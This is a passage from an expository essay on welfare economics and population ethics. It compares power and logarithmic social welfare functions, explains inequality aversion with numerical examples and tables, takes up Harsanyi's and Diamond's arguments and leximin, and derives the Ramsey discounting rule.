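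Suppose both kinds of pair are worse than (0, 0). By weak Pareto, (0, −1) is worse still than some pair with Anna above zero and Ben below, so it is worse than (0, 0). By continuity it is also worse than a pair very close to (0, 0), such as (−0.1, 0). In the same way, (−0.1, 0) is worse than some pair even closer to (0, 0), such as (0, −0.01). So (0, −0.01) is better than (−0.1, 0). But if we multiply Ben's numbers by 0.01, the fact that (0, −1) is worse than (−0.1, 0) tells us that (0, −0.01) is worse than (−0.1, 0). This is a contradiction. (The numbers 0.1 and 0.01 are only examples, and the argument works for whatever small numbers continuity gives us.)

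A parallel argument shows that the two kinds of pair cannot both be better than (0, 0), so one kind is better and the other worse. One person, say Anna, therefore decides whether a pair is better or worse than (0, 0), whatever Ben has. The rest of the proof extends Anna's power to all comparisons.

A function that ignores everyone except Anna violates anonymity. So if we think that no two people's welfare can be compared and that some lives are not worth living, we cannot keep the product form by extending it to negative numbers.

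### When every number is a harm

Some data record only harms, such as years of life lost, waiting times or error rates. Zero is then the best possible value, so the negative half of the formula above applies and we minimise the sum of h^r, where h is each person's harm. This favours equality only if r is at least 1, whereas a sum of positive welfare levels needs an exponent of 1 or less.

Minimising a sum of harms with a welfare exponent therefore concentrates harm on one person, when we want to spread it. Suppose two people can bear harms of 1 and 9, or 5 each. The sum of square roots is 4 for the unequal option and 4.47 for the equal one, and the products are 9 and 25, so minimising either measure selects the unequal option. The sum of squares is 82 for the unequal option and 50 for the equal one, so minimising it selects the equal option.

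Turning harms into benefits doesn't solve the problem, because it can change the ranking. Cousins, who calls a measure of overall harm "malfare", studies machine-learning systems that make more mistakes for some groups than for others. We can measure such systems by their mistakes or by their correct answers. Suppose one system has error rates of 1 and 10 per cent for two groups, and another has 6 per cent for both. The sum of squared error rates is 101 for the unequal system and 72 for the equal one, so the equal system is better by this measure. The rates of correct answers are 99 and 90 per cent for the unequal system and 94 per cent for both groups in the equal one. The sum of square roots, the sum of logarithms and minus the sum of 1/u all rank the unequal system higher. An error rate of 10 per cent is ten times an error rate of 1 per cent, but 99 per cent is only 1.1 times 90 per cent,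 so most of the relative inequality disappears when we count correct answers.

According to Cousins, minimising harm and maximising welfare agree in general only for the plain sum and for rules that look only at the worst-off group. When harms have no upper limit, as with the size of a forecasting error, we can't turn them into positive benefits by subtracting them from a maximum. So if zero harm is the natural reference point, we should use harms directly, with an exponent of 1 or more.

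### Income is not welfare

Economists often apply these functions to incomes or consumption. In *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, Adler and Treich (2015) distinguish the welfare function, which turns each person's situation into a welfare number, from the social welfare function, which ranks lists of those numbers. Both can be curved, the first because an extra dollar may add less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's, and the second because an extra unit of welfare may matter less when it goes to someone better off. Adler and Treich add that consumption is only one source of welfare, along with health, leisure, social relations and the environment, so people with equal incomes can have very different levels of welfare.

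Suppose a person's welfare is income to the power 1 − a, with a between 0 and 1, and the social exponent on welfare is 1 − γ. Income then has the exponent (1 − a)(1 − γ). Since inequality aversion is 1 minus the exponent, the aversion to income inequality is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − γ)

For example, if a = 0.5 and γ = 2, welfare is the square root of income, and each person's term in the social welfare function is −1/welfare = −1/√income. The combined aversion is 1 − 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5.

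Suppose two people have incomes of 10,000 and 40,000 and welfare levels of 100 and 200. An extra dollar raises the poorer person's welfare by twice as much as the richer person's, and a small gain in welfare counts four times as much at 100 as at 200. An extra dollar therefore counts eight times as much for the poorer person, which matches the ratio of their incomes, 4, raised to the power 1.5.

Mixing up these steps causes double counting. The weight of 8 on a dollar for the poorer person already reflects the fact that they get more welfare from it. If an analyst applies that weight to gains in welfare, where the right weight is 4, a dollar for the poorer person counts 2 × 8 = 16 times as much, which corresponds to an income inequality aversion of 2 rather than 1.5. An analyst can also underweight the poorer person by using the income figure of 1.5 as γ. The combined aversion is then only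 1.25, and a dollar counts 5.7 times as much instead of 8.

Multiplying out the formula gives a + (1 − a) × γ, an average of 1 and γ in which 1 has weight a. The table lists the result for several values.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| a = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.1 |

If γ is 1, the value of a makes no difference, because the logarithm of a power of income is a multiple of the logarithm of income. If γ is above 1, a higher a reduces the aversion to income inequality. A higher a means that money matters less to the rich, which increases the aversion, but it also makes welfare less unequal than income, which leaves less inequality for the social welfare function to correct. When γ is above 1, the second effect is larger.

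### Logarithmic welfare and the unit of income

If a is above 1, the usual welfare function is −1 divided by a power of income, which is negative at every income. If a is 1, it is log income, which is negative when income is below 1. We can't put either one directly into a power form. Adler and Treich say the welfare numbers must first be "zeroed out" or otherwise rescaled. If we use log income without rescaling, the result depends on whether we count income in dollars or thousands of dollars.

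Suppose welfare is log income and the social welfare function is minus the sum of 1/welfare. One option gives two people incomes of $20,000 and $100,000, and the other gives them $40,000 each.

| Unit of income | $20,000 and $100,000 | $40,000 each | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | −0.551 | −0.542 | Equal |
| Dollars | −0.1878 | −0.1887 | Unequal |

When welfare is the log of income, multiplying all incomes by 1,000 adds log 1,000 to everyone's welfare, which moves the zero. This isn't a problem for the plain sum of log incomes, because adding a constant to everyone's welfare doesn't change its ranking.

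We can fix the zero by choosing an income c0 at which welfare is zero and using log(c/c0). The unit of income then cancels, but we have to defend our choice of c0, and every income must stay above it. Or we can choose a social welfare function whose ranking doesn't change when we add the same constant to everyone's welfare, such as the Kolm–Pollak form. Applying this form to log income gives −e^(−k × log c), which equals −c^(−k). This is a negative power of income, so the ranking of income distributions is scale-invariant, with an inequality aversion of 1 + k.

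### When the number of people changes

So far the options have contained the same people, but policies on climate or child benefits can affect how many people will ever live. In a fixed population, adding a constant to g changes every total by the same amount, so we could drop constants when deriving the forms. If one option has more people, the constant is added more times to its total, which can change the ranking.

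Suppose Dora could join Anna, Ben and Carla, who each have welfare 4 whether or not she exists. If social welfare is minus the sum of 1/u, Dora's term is negative at every positive level of welfare, so adding her lowers the total even if she would be at 1,000. The same function ranks one person at 1, who scores −1, above 1,001 people at 1,000, who score −1.001. If social welfare is the sum of logarithms, whether adding Dora raises the total depends on the unit of welfare. At 2, she adds log 2 = 0.69, but in a unit ten times as large, the same life is at 0.2 and adds −1.61.

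With a positive power, adding Dora is always an improvement. This leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. With the plain sum, it takes more than 10,000 people at 0.01 to outweigh one person at 100. With square roots, it takes just over 100. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* discusses a related objection to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If a total welfare of 100 is spread over more and more people, the sum of square roots rises from 10 for one person to 20 for four people at 25 and 100 for a hundred people at 1. Ingmar Persson calls this the "desirability of welfare diffusion". *Prioritarianism for variable populations* (Brown 2007) concludes that the simplest form of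 prioritarianism fails when the population can vary, and proposes revised versions.

One revision is to compare populations by their power means. Adding Dora is then an improvement if her welfare is above the equally distributed equivalent of the others, whatever the exponent or unit. But this makes the value of adding her depend on how well off everyone else is. At 3, she lowers the average of (4, 4, 4), but she raises it if we also count enough medieval peasants at 1. If welfare can be negative, adding a life that is worth not living can also raise an average. Two people at −10 have an average of −10, and a third at −5 raises it to −8.3.

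Another revision uses a critical level α, the welfare at which adding a person is neither good nor bad. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, proposed this family, which sums g(u) − g(α) over everyone who exists. Blackorby and colleagues later showed that it follows from continuity, anonymity, the Pareto condition and separability, provided that separability also holds between populations of different sizes and that some added life is neither good nor bad. They recommend putting α above the level of a neutral life to avoid the repugnant conclusion. With α set there, however, adding someone whose life is worth living but whose welfare is below α makes things worse.

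The table shows whether adding Dora to (4, 4, 4) is an improvement, with a critical level of 2.

| Rule | Dora at 1.5 | Dora at 3 | Dora at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of √u | Better | Better | Better |
| Sum of log u | Better | Better | Better |
| Sum of log u, with a unit ten times as large | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Minus the sum of 1/u | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Power mean, any p | Worse | Worse | Better |
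| Critical level of 2, any p | Worse | Better | Better |

A positive critical level conflicts with scale invariance. If adding Dora at 2 is neither good nor bad, then by scale invariance the same must hold when we double everyone's welfare and Dora is at 4. But she would then be above the critical level, so adding her would be good. Only a critical level of zero avoids the conflict. Since logarithms and negative powers are undefined at zero, this leaves only the positive powers, which lead to the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who prefers a logarithm or a negative power when the population varies has to give up either separability between populations of different sizes, by using averages, or scale invariance, by using a positive critical level.

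As Nebel describes it in *Utils and Shmutils*, Adler and Treich use a version of the critical level in which they put the neutral life above zero and subtract its term for each person who exists. When both options have the same number of people, the subtracted terms cancel, so the ranking still depends only on the exponent.

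## Choosing the exponent by its attitude to inequality

Once we have positive welfare numbers that we can compare between people, only the exponent is left to choose. It determines how much a gain to a worse-off person counts relative to a gain to a better-off one, and so whether (4, 4, 4) or (1, 9, 9) is better.

### Why p should be at most 1

Suppose Anna's welfare is 1 and Ben's is 4. If we move one unit from Ben to Anna, they have 2 and 3. Their total welfare stays the same, the gap between them shrinks, and the transfer affects nobody else. By the Pigou–Dalton principle, the transfer cannot make things worse. But the sum of squares falls from 17 to 13, so p = 2 violates the principle. Moulin points out that the sum of squares even rises if we transfer all the welfare to one person. Here, (0, 5) scores 25.

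Such transfers are never harmful only if the slope of g does not rise with welfare. The slope is proportional to u^(p−1), which rises with u only when p > 1. The principle therefore requires p ≤ 1, or equivalently η = 1 − p ≥ 0.

With p = 1 the transfer makes no difference. Supporters of the plain sum can accept this, because a transfer of welfare, unlike a transfer of money from rich to poor, doesn't raise the total. Anyone who thinks the welfare transfer is an improvement must care about the distribution itself and choose p below 1.

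### Trade-offs and Atkinson's index

A small gain to a person at welfare u has weight u^(−η), so it is worth 4^η times as much to someone at 1 as to someone at 4. That is 1, 2, 4 or 16 times as much when η is 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket, and asked how much leakage we would tolerate. If we carry a little welfare from Ben at 4 to Anna at 1, we should tolerate a leak of up to 50 per cent when η is 0.5, 75 per cent when it is 1, and 94 per cent when it is 2.

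For larger gains the numbers differ, because each further unit counts for less than the one before. When η is 0.5, raising Anna from 1 to 2 is as good as raising Ben from 4 to 5.83. When η is 1, it is as good as raising him from 4 to 8. When η is 2, no gain to Ben is large enough to match it.

We can also express η through the equally distributed equivalent. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, used it to measure inequality. Atkinson's index is

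1 − (equally distributed equivalent)/(average)

Atkinson's index is the share of the total that we could give up without making things worse if we shared the rest equally. According to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), Atkinson took the one-parameter formula from work on risk aversion, where the same parameter measures how much a person dislikes gambles. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned this only after his own article had been accepted, according to a tribute by Aaberge et al. (2017). Atkinson worked with incomes, so his η also reflects how quickly extra money loses value to a person. Here the entries are welfare levels, and the profile is (1, 4).

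| η | Small gain at 1, compared with the same gain at 4 | Equally distributed equivalent of (1, 4) | Atkinson's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time as much | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 times | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 16 times | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1,024 times | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Towards infinity | No limit | 1 | 0.60 |

Someone with η = 1 judges that two people with a welfare of 2 each are as good an outcome as one with 1 and the other with 4. They would therefore give up a fifth of the total welfare in the unequal case, reducing it from 5 to 4, to make the two people equal.

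Atkinson's index measures only inequality, so it is a poor guide to which option is better. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, compare computer models that predict salaries for five people. One model gives everyone a benefit of 0.8. Another gives benefits of 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Whenever η is above 0, the index is 0 for the equal model and positive for the unequal one. But four people gain between 0.1 and 0.5 under the unequal model, and the fifth loses only 0.02. The equally distributed equivalent, which also takes account of the total, is higher for the unequal model until η reaches about 65.

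### Where the ranking changes

The profiles (4, 4, 4) and (1, 9, 9) are equally good when the average of u^p is the same for both, so that

(1 + 2 × 9^p)/3 = 4^p

Apart from p = 0, where both sides are always 1, the solution is p ≈ −0.14, or η ≈ 1.14. If η is below 1.14, (1, 9, 9) is better, and if it is above, (4, 4, 4) is better. Someone who is sure that η is at most 1, or sure that it is at least 1.5, can choose between the policies without a more exact value.

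As η rises, the ranking of an unequal profile against an equal one changes at most once, because the equally distributed equivalent of the unequal profile always falls. If both profiles are unequal, the ranking can change more than once. For example, (1.1, 2, 12) is better than (1, 6, 6) when η is 0, because its total is larger. Between about 0.54 and 3.16, (1, 6, 6) is better because its middle person has 6 instead of 2. Above 3.16, (1.1, 2, 12) is better again, because the ranking now depends mainly on the lowest level, which is 1.1 instead of 1. Checking only a low and a high value of η would miss the range where (1, 6, 6) is better.

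### What the three forms cap

A positive power limits how much a fall in one person's utility can lower social welfare, a negative power limits how much a rise can increase it, and the logarithm limits neither.

For example, when η is 2, g is −1/u. Raising someone from 0.5 to 1 increases g from −2 to −1, a gain of 1. Raising someone from 1 to any higher level, even a million, leaves g below 0, so the gain is less than 1. Any improvement for a person at 1, however large, is therefore worth less than raising someone from 0.5 to 1. The table gives the caps for other values of η.

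| η | A fall from 1 to 0 is as bad as this rise is good | An unlimited rise from 1 is worth no more than this rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | From 1 to 2 | No cap |
| 0.5 | From 1 to 4 | No cap |
| 0.9 | From 1 to 1,024 | No cap |
| 1 | No rise is enough | No cap |
| 1.1 | No rise is enough | From 0.001 to 1 |
| 1.5 | No rise is enough | From 0.25 to 1 |
| 2 | No rise is enough | From 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | No rise is enough | From 0.71 to 1 |

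When η is close to 1, the caps are so far away that they rarely affect practical choices. Choosing η further from 1 commits someone to definite ethical views. Someone who chooses η = 0.5 accepts that Anna may fall from 1 to zero if Ben rises from 1 to more than 4. This is much harder to accept if zero is the worst life anyone could have than if it is a neutral life, neither good nor bad for Anna. Someone who chooses η = 2 has to accept that no improvement to an already good life matters as much as a modest improvement to a poor one.

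### Many small benefits against one grave loss

The caps apply to each person separately, so they don't limit the total gain across many people. Suppose Anna falls from 4 to 0.1, while people at 9 each gain 0.1. For every η, a large enough number of these people would make up for her loss.

| η | People whose gains of 0.1 make up for Anna's loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 102 |
| 1 | 334 |
| 2 | 7,986 |
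| 5 | About 1.5 billion |

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that in some cases no number of small losses should outweigh one person's large loss. In his example, an accident has trapped Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. We can rescue him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. Scanlon holds that we should not wait for the match to end, however many millions are watching.

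This judgement is hard to build into a ranking. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2023) continues work by Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden and considers two principles. Under non-aggregation, a large enough gain to the worst-off person outweighs a small loss to each of any number of rich people. Under quantitative aggregation, a small loss to one person is acceptable if some fixed number of others each gain enough. Sakamoto proves that no consistent ranking satisfies both principles and the weak Pareto condition, even though each principle sounds moderate.

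Suppose, for example, we accept that raising a worst-off person by 2 justifies taking 0.1 from every rich person, and that taking 0.5 from one person is justified if ten others gain 1 each. Let 11 poor people have 3 each and 550 rich people have 20 each. We first raise each poor person by 2 in turn, which takes 11 steps and leaves the poor at 5 and the rich at 18.9. Then we take 0.5 from each poor person five times, and each time ten rich people gain 1. This takes 55 steps, enough for every rich person to gain once. The poor end at 2.5 and the rich at 19.9, so everyone is worse off even though we accepted every step.

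If welfare stays within a fixed range of positive levels, the power and logarithmic forms satisfy quantitative aggregation and violate non-aggregation. Sakamoto prefers a compromise, in which gains must reach a large enough proportion of the population instead of a fixed number of people. One such rule adds λ times the sum of everyone's shortfalls below a threshold, counted as negative numbers, to (1 − λ) times average welfare. With a threshold of 4 and λ = 0.2, Anna's fall from 4 to 0.1 lowers the first term by 0.78. Gains of 0.1 to everyone else raise the average by at most 0.1, which adds at most 0.08, so no number of these gains can make up for her loss. If nearly everyone in a large population gains 2, the average rises by almost 2, which adds almost 1.6 and makes the change an improvement.

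Any fixed threshold violates scale invariance, but this rule gives up more than that. It counts a unit of welfare for someone just below the threshold 1 + n/4 times as much as a unit for someone just above it, where n is the population size. That ratio is 26 in a group of a hundred people and about 25 million in a country of a hundred million. Adding people whom the choice doesn't affect can therefore change the answer, so we again have to decide who belongs to society.

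Sakamoto also admits that the rule can justify sacrificing one person. In a nation of a hundred million that Sakamoto calls Omelas, with a threshold of 0 and λ = 0.2, the rule ranks the outcome as better when one person falls from 0 to −100 and everyone else rises from 100 to 200. Replacing welfare in the average with a function that has an upper limit would prevent this result, but then large gains to people who are already well off would count for almost nothing, as they do under the negative powers. Weights that shrink geometrically with a person's rank also protect the worst off, but in one of Sakamoto's examples they let a loss of 10 to one person outweigh gains of 200 to 999,000 others.

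Defenders of additive functions can reply that we accept such trade-offs whenever we allow a convenience that carries a small risk of death, such as driving. If a million people each accept a one-in-a-million risk for a small benefit, we should expect about one to die. This reply relies on what each person prefers before knowing the outcome, and relying on those preferences leads to a different objection to every η above 0.

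### Harsanyi's argument about prospects

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked how society should rank policies whose results are uncertain. He relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, meaning the average utility weighted by probability. Harsanyi showed that if each person's preferences and society's ranking meet these conditions, and society follows the Pareto condition when it compares lotteries, then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*).

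If people want the highest expected welfare, their utilities are their welfare levels, and Harsanyi's result leaves only a plain sum. Mongin and Pivato use the sum of square roots to illustrate the conflict. Under one policy, a fair coin decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 81. Under another, it decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Each person expects 45 from the first policy and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first, which is more unequal. However the coin lands, the square roots add up to 12 under the first policy and 13 under the second, so ranking outcomes by this sum puts the second policy ahead, although both people like it less.

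The same conflict arises for every η above 0. When η is 0.5, the equally distributed equivalent of (1, 4) is 2.25, so (2.4, 2.4) is better than (1, 4), even though tossing a coin for who gets 4 would give each person an expected welfare of 2.5. The equivalent approaches 2.5 as η approaches 0 but stays below it for every positive η, so there is always an equal level between them.

We could avoid overruling people by applying the function to each person's expected welfare instead of to the outcomes. The toss then counts as (2.5, 2.5), which is better than 2.4 each. But whichever way the coin lands, the same function ranks the outcome below the 2.4 each we turned down. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) describe this as a choice between "irrationality and paternalism" for anyone who is more egalitarian than Harsanyi's theorem allows.

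There are two ways to resist the argument without giving up inequality aversion. Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from choices between lotteries need not measure welfare. Suppose Anna and Ben each maximise the expected logarithm of their own welfare, so that a certain 2 is as good to them as an even chance of 1 or 4. Their utility is then log u, neither prefers the toss to a certain 2.4, and Harsanyi's theorem leads to a sum of logarithms. So the theorem ties η to people's own aversion to risks in welfare, rather than showing that η is 0. If Anna and Ben differ in that aversion, their terms in the sum differ, which violates anonymity. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) criticises the link between η and individual risk aversion because it prevents society from being more averse to risk than its members. Mongin and Pivato think Sen's objection raises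 a real doubt but doesn't settle the matter, because additional assumptions could still make these utilities a measure of welfare.

One can also question the authority of unanimous preferences. Suppose Anna thinks the probability of rain is 60 per cent and Ben thinks it is 40 per cent. They make a bet in which Anna gains 20 units of welfare and Ben loses 25 if it rains, while Ben gains 20 and Anna loses 25 if it stays dry. Each expects to gain 2, but their total welfare falls by 5 whatever the weather. Judged by the plain sum of outcomes, the bet is therefore worse than no bet, even though both prefer it. Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious because it rests on contradictory beliefs. This reply doesn't apply to a fair coin, where everyone accepts the same probabilities.

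Raising η weakens the objection about grave losses but strengthens Harsanyi's, because it gives people more protection from such losses and overrules more unanimous preferences. Suppose a million people have 9 each. A policy would raise everyone to 9.1, except for one person, chosen by lot, who falls to 0.1. Everyone prefers the policy beforehand. Judged by its outcome, it is an improvement when η is 2 and a change for the worse when η is 5. Mongin and Pivato report that Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico found that judging policies by their outcomes typically leads to more spending on preventing dangers that threaten everyone slightly and then strike a few people very badly, such as pandemics and terrorist attacks. Adler and Sanchirico favour judging by outcomes.

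### Diamond's coin toss

Harsanyi also assumed that society should rank lotteries by an expected value. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that this leaves out fairness. If only one of two people can have the higher level, it seems fairer to toss a coin than to give it to Anna outright, although the result is equally unequal either way.

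d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a version with a further option, in which the coin decides whether both people do well or both do badly. With levels of 1 and 4 and η = 1, the options score as follows.

| Option | Expected total welfare | Expected sum of logarithms | Expected value of the equally distributed equivalent | Equally distributed equivalent of expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna gets 4 and Ben gets 1 | 5 | 1.39 | 2 | 2 |
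| The coin decides who gets 4 | 5 | 1.39 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The coin decides whether both get 4 or both get 1 | 5 | 1.39 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All three options have the same expected sum of logarithms, and their expected sums would also be equal for any other g. So averaging an additive function over the possible outcomes cannot express a preference for a fair toss, or for a shared fate over an unequal one. The equally distributed equivalent ranks riskless outcomes exactly as the sum of logarithms does, but averaging it gives different results, because under risk a function's values matter as well as its ranking.

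D'Aspremont and Gevers think many people would rank the shared fate first, the toss for who gets 4 second, and the gift to Anna last. The average of the table's last two columns gives this order, with scores of 2.5, 2.25 and 2, but neither column gives it alone.

Harsanyi replied that nobody chose who would be Anna and who would be Ben. Ben already had a fair chance of being the lucky one in the "great lottery of life", so a further toss adds nothing. But Ben knows that he is Ben, so this is little comfort to him. Mark Machina gives the example of a mother with one present and two children, who tosses a coin although she doesn't mind which child gets it. Her behaviour seems reasonable, but once the coin has favoured one child, she is about to give that child the present for certain. That is what she wanted to avoid, so she seems to have the same reason to toss again. To stop, she must hold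 that a chance someone has already had still counts.

Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends ranking policies by the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent. A coin toss that gives two people either 4 each or 1 each creates no inequality, and both prefer it to a certain 2.4 each if they care about expected welfare. The expected sum of logarithms is higher for the certain 2.4, but the expected equivalent is higher for the toss. Ranking by the expected equivalent therefore stops inequality aversion from acting as an aversion to risks that everyone shares. If the coin instead decides which person gets 4 and which gets 1, the expected equivalent is only 2, so the ranking still overrules both people's preference for the toss over 2.4. Diamond's objection also remains.

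Fleurbaey's proposal also conflicts with separability under risk, because converting the sum to an equally distributed equivalent mixes Carla's term with the others before we average over outcomes. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that the only functions of this kind that ignore the welfare of the dead are the plain sum and a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form can express any degree of inequality aversion only if welfare stays within certain limits.

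### When only the worst off count

As η rises, the equally distributed equivalent falls towards the lowest level in the profile. In the limit, the ordering becomes leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off. For any two profiles, the power form agrees with leximin once η is high enough, but the η required can be very high. For example, the power form ranks (4, 4, 4) above (3.99, 1000, 1000) only when η is above about 440. At every finite η, a large enough number of gains to better-off people outweighs a given small loss to the worst off.

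Leximin follows from Hammond equity, a stronger version of the Pigou–Dalton principle that doesn't require the worse-off person to gain as much as the better-off person loses. Any gain to the worse-off person, however small, then justifies any loss to the better-off person, however large, as long as the better-off person doesn't end up below the other. D'Aspremont and Gevers report that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity, anonymity and the Pareto condition. They add that critics object that leximin ignores how many people lose and how much.

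We can also arrive at leximin without intending to. Suppose we accept that for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some smaller loss that any number of better-off people should bear for it. This sounds much weaker than Hammond equity, but Sakamoto shows that it leads to leximin when combined with anonymity, the Pareto condition and replication invariance, which requires that copying the whole population several times never change the ranking. Suppose a gain of 0.01 to one poor person, Anna, justifies a loss of 0.001 to each rich person. In a society made of 100,000 copies of ours, we can make this trade once for each copy of Anna, so that every Anna gains 0.01 and every rich person loses 100. By replication invariance, the same exchange must be right in our own society, where only one Anna gains 0.01 and each rich person still loses 100.

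The best-known argument for putting the worst off first comes from John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Harsanyi thought they would treat every position as equally likely and maximise expected utility. Rawls rejected both steps and argued for making the lowest position as good as possible, measured by basic goods such as income and rights instead of welfare. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that Harsanyi's rule gives no guarantee against extreme inequality, while Rawls's guards against extreme deprivation but ignores everything above the minimum.

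The power forms with η between 0 and infinity lie between these positions. Heidari and colleagues interpret them in this way, as the expected utility of a randomly chosen person who dislikes risk. But the veil doesn't determine η, since cautious and bold people behind it would choose different values.

### Setting η from one's own trade-offs

Start with two lives that you can describe and whose welfare levels you are willing to put in a ratio. Suppose one is at 1 and the other at 4. Ask how many times as much a small gain in welfare matters for the worse-off person. If the answer is K and the ratio of the levels is R, then

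η = log K / log R

An answer of 3 gives η = log 3 / log 4 = 0.79. The question must be about gains in welfare, not in money.

The reader can check this answer with a different ratio. If a gain at 1 counts 3 times as much as a gain at 4, it must count 9 times as much as a gain at 16. If 9 seems far too high or too low, no single η fits both answers, and the reader has to change one of them or give up scale invariance.

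You can then work out what η = 0.79 implies in other cases. The equally distributed equivalent of (1, 4) is 2.10, so you would give up to 16 per cent of total welfare for equality. One person's fall from 1 to 0 is acceptable if another rises from 1 to more than 28. Anna's fall from 4 to 0.1 is acceptable if 197 people at 9 gain 0.1 each. If one of these results seems wrong, you can adjust η and check the others again. Someone who thinks that no gain to one other person could make up for a fall to zero needs an η of at least 1. A gain at 1 must then count at least 4 times as much as a gain at 4, which changes the answer to the original question.

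These checks usually leave a range of values, which estimates from surveys, taxes and saving may narrow. The options are best ranked at several points across the range, because their order can change and then change back, as it does for (1, 6, 6) and (1.1, 2, 12). If the range is 0.6 to 1, (1, 9, 9) is better than (4, 4, 4) throughout. If it is 0.8 to 1.5, it includes 1.14, where the two are equally good, so the choice between them stays open until you can say more about how much Anna's loss matters.

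## Applying the exponent to benefits at different dates

If Anna lives now and Ben lives a century from now, an additive function includes both of them in the same sum. The exponent that determines how much a gain to Anna counts against a gain to a richer contemporary also determines how much it counts against a gain to Ben. Economists usually apply the exponent to consumption, so η combines the falling value of extra money to a person as they get richer with the priority given to the worse off. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that economists also usually assume that everyone alive at one date consumes the same amount, which is far from harmless.

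### The Ramsey rule

An extra unit for someone who consumes c counts c^(−η). If we also give benefits less weight only because they come later, at a rate of δ a year, an extra unit at date t counts

e^(−δt) × c(t)^(−η)

The first factor falls at the rate δ. If consumption grows at the rate g, the second factor falls at the rate ηg, because a 1 per cent rise in c lowers c^(−η) by about η per cent. The whole weight therefore falls at the rate

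discount rate = δ + ηg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save. On the best saving path, the discount rate equals the return on investment. If the return were higher, saving one more unit would raise total welfare, and if it were lower, saving one unit less would.

Suppose consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and δ is 0. After a century, people are 1.02^100 = 7.2 times as rich.

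| η | Discount rate | What an extra unit counts after a century | Units that one unit now must return by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.02 | 52 |

A single value of η is enough for the whole century because scale invariance makes the relative weight of two people depend only on the ratio of their consumption levels. If consumption grows by 2 per cent every year, the ratio between one year and the next is always 1.02, so the weight falls by the same proportion each year, whether people are poor or rich. With a Kolm–Pollak function of consumption, minus the sum of e^(−kc), a 1 per cent rise in c lowers the weight by about k × c per cent, so η rises with consumption. If η is 1 today, a century of 2 per cent growth raises it to 7.2 and the discount rate from 2 per cent to over 14 per cent.

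Conversely, if the discount rate must stay constant whenever growth is constant, η cannot depend on consumption, and only the power and logarithmic forms have a constant η. Greaves writes that economists assume a constant η merely because it makes the mathematics easier, but someone who accepts scale invariance has an ethical reason to assume it.

### Where a single rate misleads

The rule is accurate only for small changes. Suppose η is 2 and a disaster would halve the consumption of people who would otherwise be 7.2 times as rich as we are. Multiplying their loss of 3.6 units by the weight of 0.02 gives 0.07, but their utility, −1/c, actually falls by 0.14, because each further unit they lose matters more than the one before. If the disaster took nine-tenths of their consumption, the estimate would be a tenth of the true loss. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* contains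 a more general form of this objection, which is that the growth term suits only very small changes in a person's wealth, whereas most choices affecting later generations involve larger ones. For such choices, we have to compare total utilities directly.

Average growth can also be the wrong rate to use when the people who pay and the people who benefit live in different countries. Suppose people in a rich country consume 10 each and pay to prevent climate damage in a poor country, where people consume 1. After a century of 2 per cent growth, people in the poor country consume 7.2, less than the payers did. An extra unit for them counts 1.2 times as much as a unit for the payers when η is 0.5, 1.4 times when it is 1 and 1.9 times when it is 2. The discount rate between the two groups is negative, so a higher η strengthens the case for paying.

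Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that people will consume 7.2 in a century and a 10 per cent chance that they will consume only 0.5. The expected weight of an extra unit for them, relative to a unit at a level of 1 today, is 0.48 when η is 0.5, 0.32 when it is 1 and 0.42 when it is 2. Raising η from 1 to 2 increases the weight because the poor future then accounts for almost all of it. So the single parameter η expresses aversion to inequality between dates, to inequality at one date and to risk. Greaves reports that several economists prefer models with a separate parameter for each, since someone could dislike inequality a great deal and risk only a little.

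### Spending now or waiting

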